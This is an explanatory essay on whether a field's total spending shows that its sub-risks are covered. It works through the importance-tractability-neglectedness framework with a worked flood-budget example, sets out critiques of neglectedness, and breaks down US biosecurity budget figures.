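# Do spending totals for a field show that its most important risks are covered?

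## What a field's total counts, and what neglectedness means

Governments, foundations and charities sort their work on large dangers into fields. Biosecurity deals with epidemics, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and AI safety deals with harm from artificial intelligence systems. Medical research and the prevention of nuclear war are older fields. People usually describe the state of a field with one number, such as the dollars it receives in a year or the number of people who work in it. From that number, they often conclude that somebody must be dealing with the main dangers in a field that receives billions, and that everything in a field that receives little must be neglected.

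Both conclusions infer something about the parts of a field from the whole. A *total* is the sum of one kind of resource (money, staff, papers or documents) that someone has assigned to the whole field. A *sub-risk* is one distinct way harm can arise within the field, such as an engineered pandemic in biosecurity. *Coverage* is how much current work reduces a sub-risk, not how much people spend in its name. The question is how much we can infer about coverage from a total.

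It can mislead in either direction. Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, points out that most charitable effort for animals goes to causes like the Donkey Sanctuary, one of Britain's best-funded animal charities, which gives working donkeys a comfortable retirement. Philanthropic work to end factory farming, where he sees suffering on a far larger scale, gets about $400 million a year. A donor who looked only at the sum for "animal welfare" would not see this. Ageing is a case of the opposite error. Very little money goes to research aimed directly at its causes, but according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, most of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research, which has a far larger budget and a different label. (80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, advises people on how to do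 good with their careers.)

### Money, staff, papers and documents

Money is the most common count, and its main weakness is that the total depends on which work is labelled as part of the field. 80,000 Hours separates "direct effort", by groups that consciously work on a problem, from "indirect effort", by groups that help with it while pursuing something else. It normally counts only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and its usefulness is hard to judge. It corrects for this by giving a problem a lower solvability score where most of the useful work happens indirectly, since doubling direct effort would then solve less of the problem. The correction is sensible, but a spending figure quoted on its own doesn't include it.

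A money total also covers a particular period and place. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 essay on back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs), warns against comparing two problems using only part of the spending on them, such as one year's spending in the United States. If Americans care unusually much about one problem, or spending on it is rising fast, the comparison gives the wrong spending ratio for the world as a whole.

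Staff counts include work that costs little, but they weight all workers equally. 80,000 Hours believes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. If that is even roughly right, two fields of 200 people each can get very different amounts done. Staff counts can also miss people who describe their work differently. In an example from *ITN 201*, a count of people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making" leaves out everyone who helps institutions make better decisions without using the phrase.

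A count of papers includes only what researchers chose to publish, so it leaves out work that a company or ministry keeps to itself. It gives a short comment the same weight as the result of five years in a laboratory. It also covers only one kind of activity. Holden Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, observed that a policy area may have a great deal of academic research but very little work by think tanks. There may be many papers on a danger even if nobody has tried to put any of them into practice.

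A count of policy documents is an even weaker measure of coverage, because a strategy that mentions a danger in one paragraph counts the same as a regulation that forces laboratories to change their practice. *ITN 201* notes that a problem people discuss a great deal may not be getting much investment, and this applies to papers as well. A count of documents does measure official attention fairly well, which is useful because attention often has to come before money.

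### Where the three factors come from

People usually judge whether a problem deserves more resources by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the problem fully. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is how few resources the problem already receives, and so how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents. Some writers call these scale, solvability and uncrowdedness.

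The framework grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project that the American charity evaluator GiveWell ran to look for good giving opportunities of any kind. The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its early list of what makes a good cause, in Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012), included a shortage of other strong philanthropists. It also included good performance by the strong philanthropists already there, on the grounds that if they keep getting excellent results, there is probably room for more. So even at the start, the presence of other funders did not always count against a cause.

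Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, soon put the idea more briefly in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), where he proposed choosing causes by "potential impact" together with "underinvestment by other philanthropists". A year later, *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) described a search for causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. Low funding was therefore never meant to count on its own. *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* then listed importance, tractability and crowdedness side by side.

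Coefficient Giving still uses the three criteria, but it reports in its current *Strategic Cause Selection* that it now places significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge more than a few years ahead. It still thinks the first dollars into a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect. But it will also work in crowded areas if they are important enough, since a donor who knows such an area well can often find a specific opportunity that others have missed.

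All of this was meant to help a new donor decide where to put the next dollar. Whether existing work has made a danger smaller is a different question, and using the same terms for both can hide the difference.

### The product of three ratios

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a quantitative version in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours adopted it. It defines each factor as a ratio:

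- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done ÷ extra dollar. This is the *marginal value* of money, which is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average for the dollars already spent. Fixed units also make it harder to count the same advantage under two headings, which was easy to do in the informal version.

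Suppose people in a district lose 1,000 years of healthy life every year because of dirty wells, and the district spends $100,000 a year on cleaning them. Its engineers expect that doubling the budget would remove a tenth of the remaining harm.

- Importance is 1,000 healthy years for 100% of the problem, or 10 years for each percent solved.
- Tractability is 10% of the problem for a 100% increase in resources, or 0.1% solved for each 1% increase.
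- Neglectedness is 0.001% for each dollar, since $1,000 would raise the budget by 1%.

The product is 10 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.001 healthy years per dollar. An extra $1,000 buys one year of healthy life. (This spreads the effect of the doubling evenly. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling solves about the same share. On such a curve the first extra 1% would solve about 0.14% of the problem rather than 0.10%, and the $1,000 would buy closer to a year and a half.)

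If the district already spends $1 million and everything else is unchanged, the same $1,000 is a 0.1% increase and buys a tenth of a healthy year. If the wells also turn out to cause the loss of 10,000 healthy years instead of 1,000, the $1,000 buys a full year again. The budget enters the calculation only through neglectedness, and a tenfold increase in importance offsets a tenfold increase in budget.

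These figures don't show how many wells are already clean. The 1,000 years count only the harm that remains, so the district's $100,000 may have removed nine tenths of the original harm or almost none of it. A problem can therefore be neglected and still be well covered. If a village permanently seals its one dangerous mineshaft, it spends nothing on the shaft the following year. Measured by spending, the shaft is then completely neglected, even though the risk is fully covered.

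Cotton-Barratt reached nearly the same formula by considering research on a problem of unknown difficulty. He assumed that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is the total invested so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He had not set out to reproduce these three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are robust.

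In this version z is a field's spending summed over all past years, whereas the total people quote for a field is nearly always one year's spending. Under steady growth, z is roughly the annual spending divided by the growth rate, so it is about twenty times the present annual budget for a field growing by 5% a year, but only about twice the budget for one that doubles every year.

Cotton-Barratt still uses annual spending for quick estimates, and he tries the method on nuclear fusion. He assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year from success, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has invested a hundred times as much as it has so far. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 for each dollar, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the result would fall only by half, to about $11, if success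 required ten thousand times the past investment instead of a hundred. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability, although it involves the most guesswork of the three, usually cannot change the result by more than a factor of ten or so. He makes an exception for problems that may be impossible to solve or that certainly cannot be solved for a long time.

Errors in the other two factors become errors in the answer. He calls neglectedness a tricky empirical question and importance a trickier, speculative one. 80,000 Hours is cautious about its own scores for the same reason. It scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, and it is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their total scores differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference.

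### Field, sub-risk and intervention

All three ratios depend on what counts as "the problem". *Granularity* is how broad a category someone uses when adding up resources. The three levels that matter most are the field, the sub-risk and the intervention.

Suppose a family spends $1,200 a year on home safety, with $1,100 going to a burglar alarm and $100 to servicing a fire extinguisher. The family has no smoke alarm. The field, home safety, gets $1,200. A sub-risk, fire at night, gets $100, and an intervention, a smoke alarm outside the bedrooms, gets nothing. All three figures are correct. An insurer comparing the family's spending with its neighbours' can use the $1,200, but a parent deciding how to spend a spare $20 needs the figure for the smoke alarm.

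The borders between the levels are a matter of convenience. In 2013 Karnofsky chose the "cause" as his unit, which he defined as a set of problems whose workers are likely to deal with one another and whose evaluation calls for overlapping knowledge. That suits a foundation that has to hire specialists. A commenter on the essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* lists more levels, from international development through global health, malaria and malaria nets to the nets in one village, and notes that one can draw the line between "problem" and "solution" at any of several levels. Neglectedness depends on where the line is, so anyone calculating it has to use the same borders for importance as for spending. A parent who compares the harm from every kind of accident at home with the zero dollars spent on smoke alarms will greatly overestimate the value of a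 smoke alarm.

### Importance as a forecast

The importance of common harms can be estimated from records. 80,000 Hours can state that cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7% because epidemiologists count cases and deaths. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Todd judges that a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as a large nuclear war or warming of more than 6°C. This judgement may be reasonable, but it compares three events that have happened rarely or never.

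The resulting uncertainty is easy to underrate. Suppose two forecasters consider a disaster that would kill a million people. One puts its chance at 1 in 100 per year and the other at 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year by the first estimate and 100 by the second, so the forecasters disagree about the risk's importance by a factor of a hundred, even though they agree on how much everyone spends. A decade without the disaster would not settle the disagreement, because both forecasters expect that outcome. Its probability is about 90% if the first is right and about 99.9% if the second is.

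It is also hard to tell whether a risk is covered. A programme that halves the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of a decade without one from about 90% to about 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would not show whether the programme had worked. In 2012, Karnofsky looked at what 82 foundations were doing about global catastrophes. He found two working on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats, but he thought it extremely difficult to gauge whether such projects succeed, because they concern events of such low probability. Saying that a field covers its worst dangers therefore partly means forecasting how likely those dangers would be with and without the work, and a budget doesn't show either probability.

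## How neglectedness changes when a field is divided

Forecasts of importance are rough, but suppose that someone has a good one for every danger in a field and also knows how much money goes to each. They can then calculate what the field's total leaves out. (The derivation and the flood example below are this reference's own calculation.)

Suppose a region spends $100 million a year on flood protection. Floods can come from burst dams, overflowing rivers, or street drains that back up in heavy rain. Drains back up every winter and residents complain about them, so drains get $70 million. Rivers get $25 million. Dams, none of which has failed in living memory, get $5 million.

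### What the next dollar is worth

A sub-risk's *weight* is its importance multiplied by its tractability, which comes to the good that a given percentage increase in spending would do. Write w for the weight and x for the spending in millions of dollars. With the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the benefit from one sub-risk is w·ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the benefit for the region is the sum:

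w₁·ln(x₁) + w₂·ln(x₂) + w₃·ln(x₃)

The graph of each of these terms rises steeply and then flattens. In an essay on the three-factor framework, Donny Feng calls this concavity and points out that the slope at any point is the marginal impact. The slope of w·ln(x) is w/x, so the next million dollars spent on a sub-risk does about w/x units of good.

Someone who knows only a field's total weight, W, and total spending, X, will naturally calculate W/X. This figure is correct for a dollar divided among the sub-risks in the same proportions as existing spending. A sub-risk with weight w and spending x gets x/X of that dollar, and money spent there does w/x of good per dollar, so its share does w/X of good. Adding this up over all the sub-risks gives W/X.

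A dollar aimed at a single sub-risk is worth W/X multiplied by the *share ratio*, which is the sub-risk's share of the weight divided by its share of the spending:

w/x = (W/X) × (w/W) ÷ (x/X)

A share ratio above 1 means that the sub-risk gets less money than its weight suggests. W/X is the same for every sub-risk in the field, so sub-risks differ in neglectedness only because their share ratios differ, and nobody can work out those ratios from a total. The average share ratio, weighted by spending, is always exactly 1. W/X can therefore be the same whether a field divides its money perfectly or very badly.

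### The flood budget

Let the unit of good be one life saved, and let the weights be 50 for dams, 30 for rivers and 20 for drains.

| | Weight | Spending | Lives saved per extra $1m | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 50 | $5m | 10 | 10 |
| Rivers | 30 | $25m | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Drains | 20 | $70m | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Whole field | 100 | $100m | 1 | 1 |

(The last two columns match only because W/X happens to be 1.)

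A donor who relied on the bottom row would expect $1 million to save one life, but it would save nearly ten if spent on dams and less than a third of one if spent on drains. Moving $1 million from drains to dams would save about 9.1 lives and lose 0.3, without changing the region's $100 million total. Adding $1 million in the existing proportions would save only one life.

Suppose that after a wet winter the government adds $100 million, all of it for drains. Total spending doubles and the field figure falls from 1 to 0.5, so flood protection looks half as neglected. But dams still get $5 million, and the next million spent on them still saves about ten lives. Their share ratio rises from 10 to 20. The extra money for drains saves 20·ln(170/70), or about 18 lives. If the government had split that money between dams and rivers in the best way, the money would have saved about 159.

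The same method gives a rough measure of how well a field spends its money. With logarithmic returns, the best division is in proportion to weight, because w/x is then equal for every sub-risk and moving money between them would not save more lives. Compared with a baseline of $1 million for each sub-risk, the region's original budget saves 50·ln(5) + 30·ln(25) + 20·ln(70), or about 262 lives. A budget of Y million divided 50:30:20 saves 100·ln(Y) − 103. The two are equal when ln(Y) is 3.65, so the original $100 million does only as much good as about $38.5 million divided in proportion to weight. The windfall for drains doubles the total to $200 million but raises this equivalent to only about $46 million, an increase of less than 20%.

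### When the weights change

These results depend on estimated weights. Suppose a new survey shows that the dams are in much better condition than anyone thought, and engineers cut the weight for dams from 50 to 5. With the budget unchanged, the next million would now save one life if spent on dams and 1.2 if spent on rivers, which become the best place for it.

Dams rank first as long as their weight stays above 6, so the ranking holds if that weight was overestimated eightfold but not if it was overestimated tenfold. Forecasts of rare disasters can easily differ by more than tenfold. If they differ a hundredfold, the next million spent on dams might save ten lives or only a tenth of a life, and the lower figure would place dams below drains.

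With a weight of 5, dams still have a share ratio of 1.8 (9% of the weight divided by 5% of the money). They are underfunded compared with the field as a whole, but rivers, at 2.2, are more underfunded. A sub-risk that gets less than its share therefore should not necessarily get the next dollar.

### The slicing error

Dividing a field can uncover neglected work, but it can also make work look neglected when it isn't. Suppose the region has ten similar dams. Each has a weight of 5 and spending of $0.5 million, a tenth of the original figures. The value of the next million on any of them is 5/0.5, or 10, the same as for all the dams together. Dividing a field into equal parts leaves w/x unchanged, provided the weight is divided along with the spending.

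Now suppose a campaigner for one dam divides the death toll from every possible dam failure by the $0.5 million that this dam receives. The result is 50/0.5, so the dam seems to offer 100 lives per million dollars. The same trick can make even the most crowded part of the field look neglected. If the region has a hundred neighbourhoods that each get $0.7 million for drains, and someone credits one neighbourhood with the whole region's weight of 20, its drains score 29, almost three times the true score for dams.

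*ITN 201* lists this among the common pitfalls of quick estimates. The mistake is usually harder to spot than in the drains example. Typically, an appeal gives the deaths from a whole disease in one sentence and the budget for just one treatment in the next.

An analyst can check a division by averaging the slices' scores, weighted by spending. The result must equal the score of the whole. In the flood budget, the slice with 5% of the money scores 10, the slice with 25% scores 1.2 and the slice with 70% scores 0.29, which averages to 1. If every slice looks more neglected than the whole, the analyst has counted some of the importance more than once.

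Interventions need extra care because several of them may prevent the same deaths. Suppose a stronger spillway and a good warning siren would each prevent 80% of the deaths from a dam failure if used alone. If both are built and they work independently, the spillway prevents 80% of the deaths and the siren prevents 80% of the remaining 20%, or another 16%. An estimate of 80% for the siren is therefore correct only if nobody builds the spillway.

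### Other shapes of returns

For a very small gift today, w/x doesn't depend on the logarithm if somebody has measured tractability at the present level of spending. People rarely measure it, and usually guess it from other problems or from the same problem at an earlier stage. The shape of the curve then matters a great deal. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argues that it is difficult to infer the value of the next dollar from the resources already invested, because diminishing returns can have different scales and shapes.

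The flood budget shows how much the rate of diminishing returns can matter. Suppose an extra million would save 50, 30 and 20 lives in the three sub-risks if each had only $1 million. If the value of an extra million is inversely proportional to spending, as on a logarithmic curve, the next million on dams is worth 35 times the next million on drains. If the value is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, dams are worth only about 9 times as much, and if it is inversely proportional to the square, about 490 times. The ranking is the same in all three cases, but anyone comparing dams with a cause outside the field needs to know which curve is right.

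One reason to expect different curves is that problems differ in size. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that returns should diminish more slowly on a problem that needs more work, because it contains more easy tasks. It gives the example of building a robust system of global governance, which involves vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. The same budget might use up the best opportunities against the disease and barely begin on governance. If returns were purely logarithmic, size would make no difference, because stretching the curve along the money axis leaves its slope at a given level of spending unchanged. But a logarithm rises without limit, while real benefits have a maximum, such as preventing every flood. Every real curve must therefore eventually become flatter than a logarithm, probably at a higher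 level of spending for a larger problem.

#### Start-up costs and all-or-nothing projects

If nobody spends anything on a sub-risk, w/x requires division by zero. *Against neglectedness* raises the same objection to tractability, which is undefined when there are no resources to increase by a percentage. As spending approaches zero, the formula gives the next dollar an ever higher value, which is usually wrong. The first people to work on a problem have to learn the subject without teachers, hire beginners, and persuade supporters who have never heard of it. Saulius Šimčikas argued in 2020 that a cause can be too neglected for this reason. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Neglectedness*, his view is that more neglected causes tend to offer more expected value, but set-up costs may break this pattern as neglect approaches its maximum.

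Suppose engineers must spend $8 million surveying all the dams and buying special equipment before they can strengthen any. The current $5 million for dams then saves no lives, and adding $2 million would save none either, while the same gift would save 2.3 lives if spent on rivers. A $10 million gift would raise spending on dams to $15 million. If the benefit grows logarithmically from the $8 million mark, that gift would save 50·ln(15/8), or 31 lives, compared with 10 if spent on rivers. The value of neglected work therefore depends on the size of the gift. Five donors with $2 million each should avoid dams unless they can agree to fund them together.

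Some projects pay off only when they are finished. *Against neglectedness* calls them "clustered value problems" and gives eliminating an infectious disease, inventing a vaccine and achieving cold fusion as examples. The essay argues that if such a project takes a fixed amount of work, every unit of work contributes equally and diminishing returns hardly matter. The better-funded project can even be the better choice. Suppose two vaccines each need $100 million, and one has raised $90 million and the other $20 million. A donor with $10 million can finish the first vaccine but not the second.

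This argument holds only when people know how much work remains. When they don't, Cotton-Barratt's model of research applies, and the next dollar is worth less the more people have already spent without success. Past spending is therefore encouraging for a half-built dam but discouraging for a search that has found nothing in fifty years.

#### Work that serves several sub-risks

The formula also leaves out spending on one sub-risk that helps with another. Suppose that $20 million of the drains budget pays for a weather service whose warnings protect people from all three kinds of flood, and that a dollar spent on it helps against each kind as much as a dollar spent directly. Effective spending is then $25 million for dams, $45 million for rivers and $70 million for drains. The next million spent only on dams saves two lives instead of ten. The best purchase is now the weather service, where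 another million saves almost three lives (2 from dam failures, 0.67 from rivers and 0.29 from drains).

This depends on how much a dollar spent on warnings is worth compared with a dollar spent directly on dams or rivers. If it is worth a quarter as much, dams have effective spending of $10 million, and the next million spent on them saves five lives, while a million for the weather service saves 1.8 lives. Multi-purpose spending can thus cover a sub-risk that seems to get almost nothing, but somebody has to judge how much of that spending helps.

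#### Defences that fail at their weakest point

Adding up benefits assumes that money spent on one part of a defence helps regardless of the state of the other parts. A levee around a town doesn't work like that, because water comes in at the lowest stretch. Suppose the levee has three equally long stretches that have received $5 million, $25 million and $70 million, and that height depends only on money. The town is then no safer than if each stretch had received $5 million, for a total of $15 million. On the additive formula, the same division was worth $38.5 million. When a defence fails at its weakest point, a total exaggerates coverage even more than when benefits add up, and money spent anywhere else adds no protection.

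A similar problem arises when each of several dangers could destroy everything. Suppose that over a century a town has a 50% chance of being destroyed by a dam failure and an independent 10% chance of being destroyed by its river. Its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Removing the river danger raises this only to 50%, because half the time the dam would have destroyed the town anyway. Removing the dam danger raises it to 90%. For risks of one or two percent, the interaction is tiny and adding the risks is accurate enough. For large risks, the interaction makes work on the smaller danger worth less than its probability suggests.

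### Is low spending a good guide?

Even people who accept the arithmetic disagree about whether neglectedness is worth measuring, partly because the word has more than one meaning. Oesterheld distinguishes three: calling a cause neglected can mean that more money would lead to more promising work, that you care about it much more than the rest of society does, or that few people and dollars go to it. Donors want to know the first. The other two are easier to measure, and Oesterheld expects that most people use them in practice, but they matter only as signs of the first.

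*Against neglectedness* argues that neglectedness is a poor guide to priorities. It objects that the intermediate quantities in the 80,000 Hours formula cancel, so any other quantities could take their place. It adds that the measure, the percentage increase in resources, can be smaller for a larger contribution. A gift of $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets, increases its resources by 0.1% if it has already received $100,000, whereas a gift of $200 after $1 million increases them by only 0.02%. After seeing a draft, 80,000 Hours replied that its tractability factor is really an elasticity, the percentage change in results for each percentage change in resources. *Against neglectedness* argues that this new label doesn't solve the problem.

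The cancelling is real, but it is harmless if the separate factors are easier to estimate than their product. If an engineer can say that a $1 million gate on a particular dam will save 12 lives, a donor doesn't need the $5 million or the weight of 50. Usually no engineer can say this, so breaking up the question may help. Oesterheld notes that under certain idealised definitions the product of the three factors equals expected value, but the factors are then no longer rules of thumb, and he doubts that people usually apply them this way. The result for the two gifts is what we should expect if returns diminish, and it is a defect only where they don't.

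The essay's stronger objection is that diminishing returns have to be checked for each field. They assume that people do the best things first, and often people don't. Of the 76 charities on Wikipedia's list of British animal charities, the essay counted 4 that appeared to focus on factory farming. If earlier money went to poor options, the good ones are still available, however large the total. Some spending also cancels other spending. Among people who worry about climate change, some campaign for nuclear power and others against it, and both campaigns add to the total for climate change. If they balanced exactly, the field would look less neglected but nothing would have improved. This is a strong argument against judging a field by its total, but a weaker one against counting the money for each sub-risk, because the flood budget also started with a poor choice and a breakdown reveals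 it.

#### Neglected for a reason

Other donors may have good reasons for spending little on a risk. If everyone in the region shared the same values, had the same information and wanted to save as many lives as possible, they would move money until the next million spent would save the same number of lives everywhere. Differences in spending would then reflect differences in importance, and anything that received no money would not be worth funding, so neglectedness would be useless as a guide to where to give.

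A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, who works in biotechnology, gives an example of why we might be a little suspicious of neglected solutions in crowded fields. The commenter was applying to a start-up that makes sensors from aptamers, a technology for recognising molecules. The start-up had almost no competitors making aptamer sensors, but a great many selling other laboratory tests. Someone who counted only aptamer companies might think they had found a gap that customers wanted filled.

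Donors have to judge how far to defer to other funders, but they can easily calculate the effect of doing so. A rational funder would choose the region's budget of 5, 25 and 70 if the weights were also 5, 25 and 70. A donor who gives this view as much credence as the first set of weights would average the two, which gives 27.5 for dams, 27.5 for rivers and 45 for drains. The next million then saves 5.5 lives if spent on dams, 1.1 on rivers and 0.64 on drains. Dams still come first, but their advantage over drains falls from 35 times to less than 9, and it disappears if the donor defers completely.

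How much we can infer from a risk's small budget depends on why it is small. If dams get little money because failures are rare and nobody complains until one happens, the low budget is hardly any evidence about their importance. It is much stronger evidence when several competent engineers have studied dams and moved on to other work. Deferring completely to existing spending makes most sense where funders compare the same options and share the same aims. Public budgets and charities seldom meet that condition across a whole field, and many funders never compare one sub-risk with another.

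#### The next worker

A spending total is a particularly poor guide for someone deciding where to work. Dollars are interchangeable, but a field needs people with different skills, and *Against neglectedness* argues that a small number of unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems. If so, how well a person suits a job could matter more than how crowded the field is. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied in a comment on the essay that the organization's framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. The commenter also suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent.

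On that measure, if funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, one more worker adds twice as much to effective resources as before. Whether the worker also does twice as much good depends on the returns to those resources. If returns are logarithmic, the benefit is half the weight times ln(funding) plus half the weight times ln(number of workers), so the value of the next worker depends only on how many workers there already are. A large rise in funding would then be no reason for a worker to join or avoid the field.

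#### Neglected solutions in crowded fields

Linda Linsefors, who wrote the essay on neglected solutions, proposes counting the people and dollars that go to a particular solution instead of those that go to the problem. 80,000 Hours used mass immunisation of children as an example of work that already has plenty of support, but immunisation is itself a solution to the problem of disease. If the world spent just as much on disease but nothing on vaccines, vaccination would be neglected even though disease would not be.

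Linsefors admits that there are more solutions than problems, that nobody can list them all, and that some don't yet exist. It is also hard to find out how much money each one receives. Her example of a neglected climate solution is preserving rainforests, which she says only a few organisations work on. A commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions of this kind, and said from memory that conservation philanthropy is larger than all of climate philanthropy. If the commenter is right, much of the money for forests was listed under another heading. A count for a narrow category is more likely to miss money than a count for a broad one, because more of the relevant work falls outside the label.

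Commenters also disagree about how much is gained by dividing fields at all. One argues that choosing the field accounts for most of the success of bed nets. By the estimates quoted there, giving cash to very poor people does about 100 times as much direct good as spending the money in a rich country, and bed nets do more than 1,000 times as much, so the decision to help the global poor supplies a factor of 100 and the choice of nets another 10. Another commenter objects that official development aid comes to nearly $200 billion a year, which is hard to call neglected, and that antiretroviral drugs for HIV and bed nets, both within global health, have differed about a hundredfold in expected results. The first replies that much of that aid serves political aims.

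In the terms of the flood example, they disagree about whether W/X or the share ratio varies more. The value of a targeted dollar is multiplied by both, so a donor who ignores either one can be wrong by as much as it varies. Time also limits how finely it is useful to divide a field. Another comment on the essay points out that a person can aim at a broad cause for 5, 10 or even 20 years, but the best solutions within it will usually have changed by then. A donor with a spare $1 million can act on this year's $5 million budget for dams, but that budget will have changed by the time a student who trains as a dam engineer because of it graduates.

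## Biosecurity budgets and the worst pandemics

Biosecurity has no agreed spending total like the $100 million a year in the flood example. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks. It puts US biodefence spending alone at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. But an older 80,000 Hours profile, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, gives about $3 billion for US biosecurity in 2019, less than a fifth of the newer profile's figure for that year.

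### Where the totals come from

Gregory Lewis, the biosecurity researcher who wrote the older profile, explains his calculation in a note. He started with about $14 billion that the US government budgeted for "health security", which includes protection against nuclear and chemical dangers as well as disease. He counted $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness, and left out the other 77%. He thinks some of the excluded money, which funds programmes that prepare for many hazards, probably also helps against biological risks.

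His $14 billion is close to the totals that researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published each year. Their *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) put the request for 2019 at $13.6 billion. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (2017), by two of the researchers, Watson and Watson, breaks down the $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017. More than half went to general preparedness programmes, about 20% to nuclear and radiological threats, 13% to bioterrorism, 10% to pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and 3% to chemical threats. An analyst could therefore use the same budget to put "biosecurity" spending that year at $1.7 billion by counting only bioterrorism, at $3 billion by adding pandemics, or at more than $9 billion by adding general preparedness.

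Watson and Watson noted that neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracked these programmes as a whole, so no official count could settle the matter at the time. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) explains why. Each department negotiated its own request with the budget office. The budget office gave Congress no government-wide analysis of biodefence, and several congressional subcommittees then decided on separate programmes.

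Congress later ordered a yearly analysis, which led to the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). It counts $11.3 billion requested for fiscal 2023 across 16 departments and agencies, 59% of it for the Department of Health and Human Services. When a programme also had other aims, officials estimated what percentage of it was biodefence. This choice can greatly change a total. If a hospital programme costs $100 million and a fifth of its work concerns biological threats, it adds $20 million to a count made this way but $100 million to a count of whole programmes.

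The Office of Management and Budget's total left out classified programmes, emergency money for COVID-19, and a separate request for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats. Spread evenly, that request would have added $17.6 billion a year and raised the total to about $29 billion.

The newer 80,000 Hours figures must also use a broad definition, since their $17 billion for 2019 is more than the whole health security request for that year, which included nuclear and chemical programmes. These figures show spending growing by about 60%, from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. Comparing the $27 billion with Lewis's $3 billion for 2019 would suggest ninefold growth instead. For a detailed account of US spending, 80,000 Hours refers readers to the *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), a chart of US biodefence investments by the Council on Strategic Risks,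 a think tank.

Even when the definition stays the same, a total can change for reasons that have little to do with protection. The request for fiscal 2023 was $782 million lower than spending in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget attributes the drop partly to the end of extra services provided during a wave of COVID-19, and partly to the timing of stockpile contracts and to projects that agencies had paid for in advance.

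### What the US budgets contained

US biodefence spending grew quickly after someone posted anthrax spores to news outlets and two senators in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* summarises an early count by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The Center found that the government had spent or allocated more than $36 billion. Only 2% of this, roughly $700 million, was for stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

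According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), money for prevention more than doubled after fiscal 2007, although most spending still went to developing and buying medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and tests). The total requested for fiscal 2009 was 39% higher than the year before, but only about 5% higher without Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures for civilians. BioShield accounted for $2.2 billion of the increase, which Congress had already promised in 2004.

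A small share for prevention doesn't prove that prevention was underfunded, since diplomacy costs less than vaccines. But some prevention work clearly was short of money. Lewis reports that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Its members had to end their 2018 meeting a day early because the money ran out. More money would have fixed that problem, but it would not have given the treaty a way to verify that its members comply. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

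The Office of Management and Budget gives a more recent breakdown, for fiscal 2023:

| Purpose | Requested | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | $5,861m | 52% |
| Response | $1,209m | 11% |
| Surveillance and detection | $635m | 6% |
| Prevention | $264m | 2% |
| Recovery | $204m | 2% |
| Threat awareness | $200m | 2% |
| Mitigation | $1m | under 0.1% |
| Not categorised | $2,898m | 26% |

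Prevention again gets about 2%, but this figure is uncertain. The report's summary gives 6%, while the table gives only about 3% even if we exclude uncategorised spending. Uncategorised spending is eleven times prevention spending, so if a tenth of it went to prevention, the true figure would be more than twice as high. Officials also split money equally when a programme had several purposes. A $90 million programme for prevention, surveillance and response therefore adds $30 million to each, even if it spends only $5 million on prevention.

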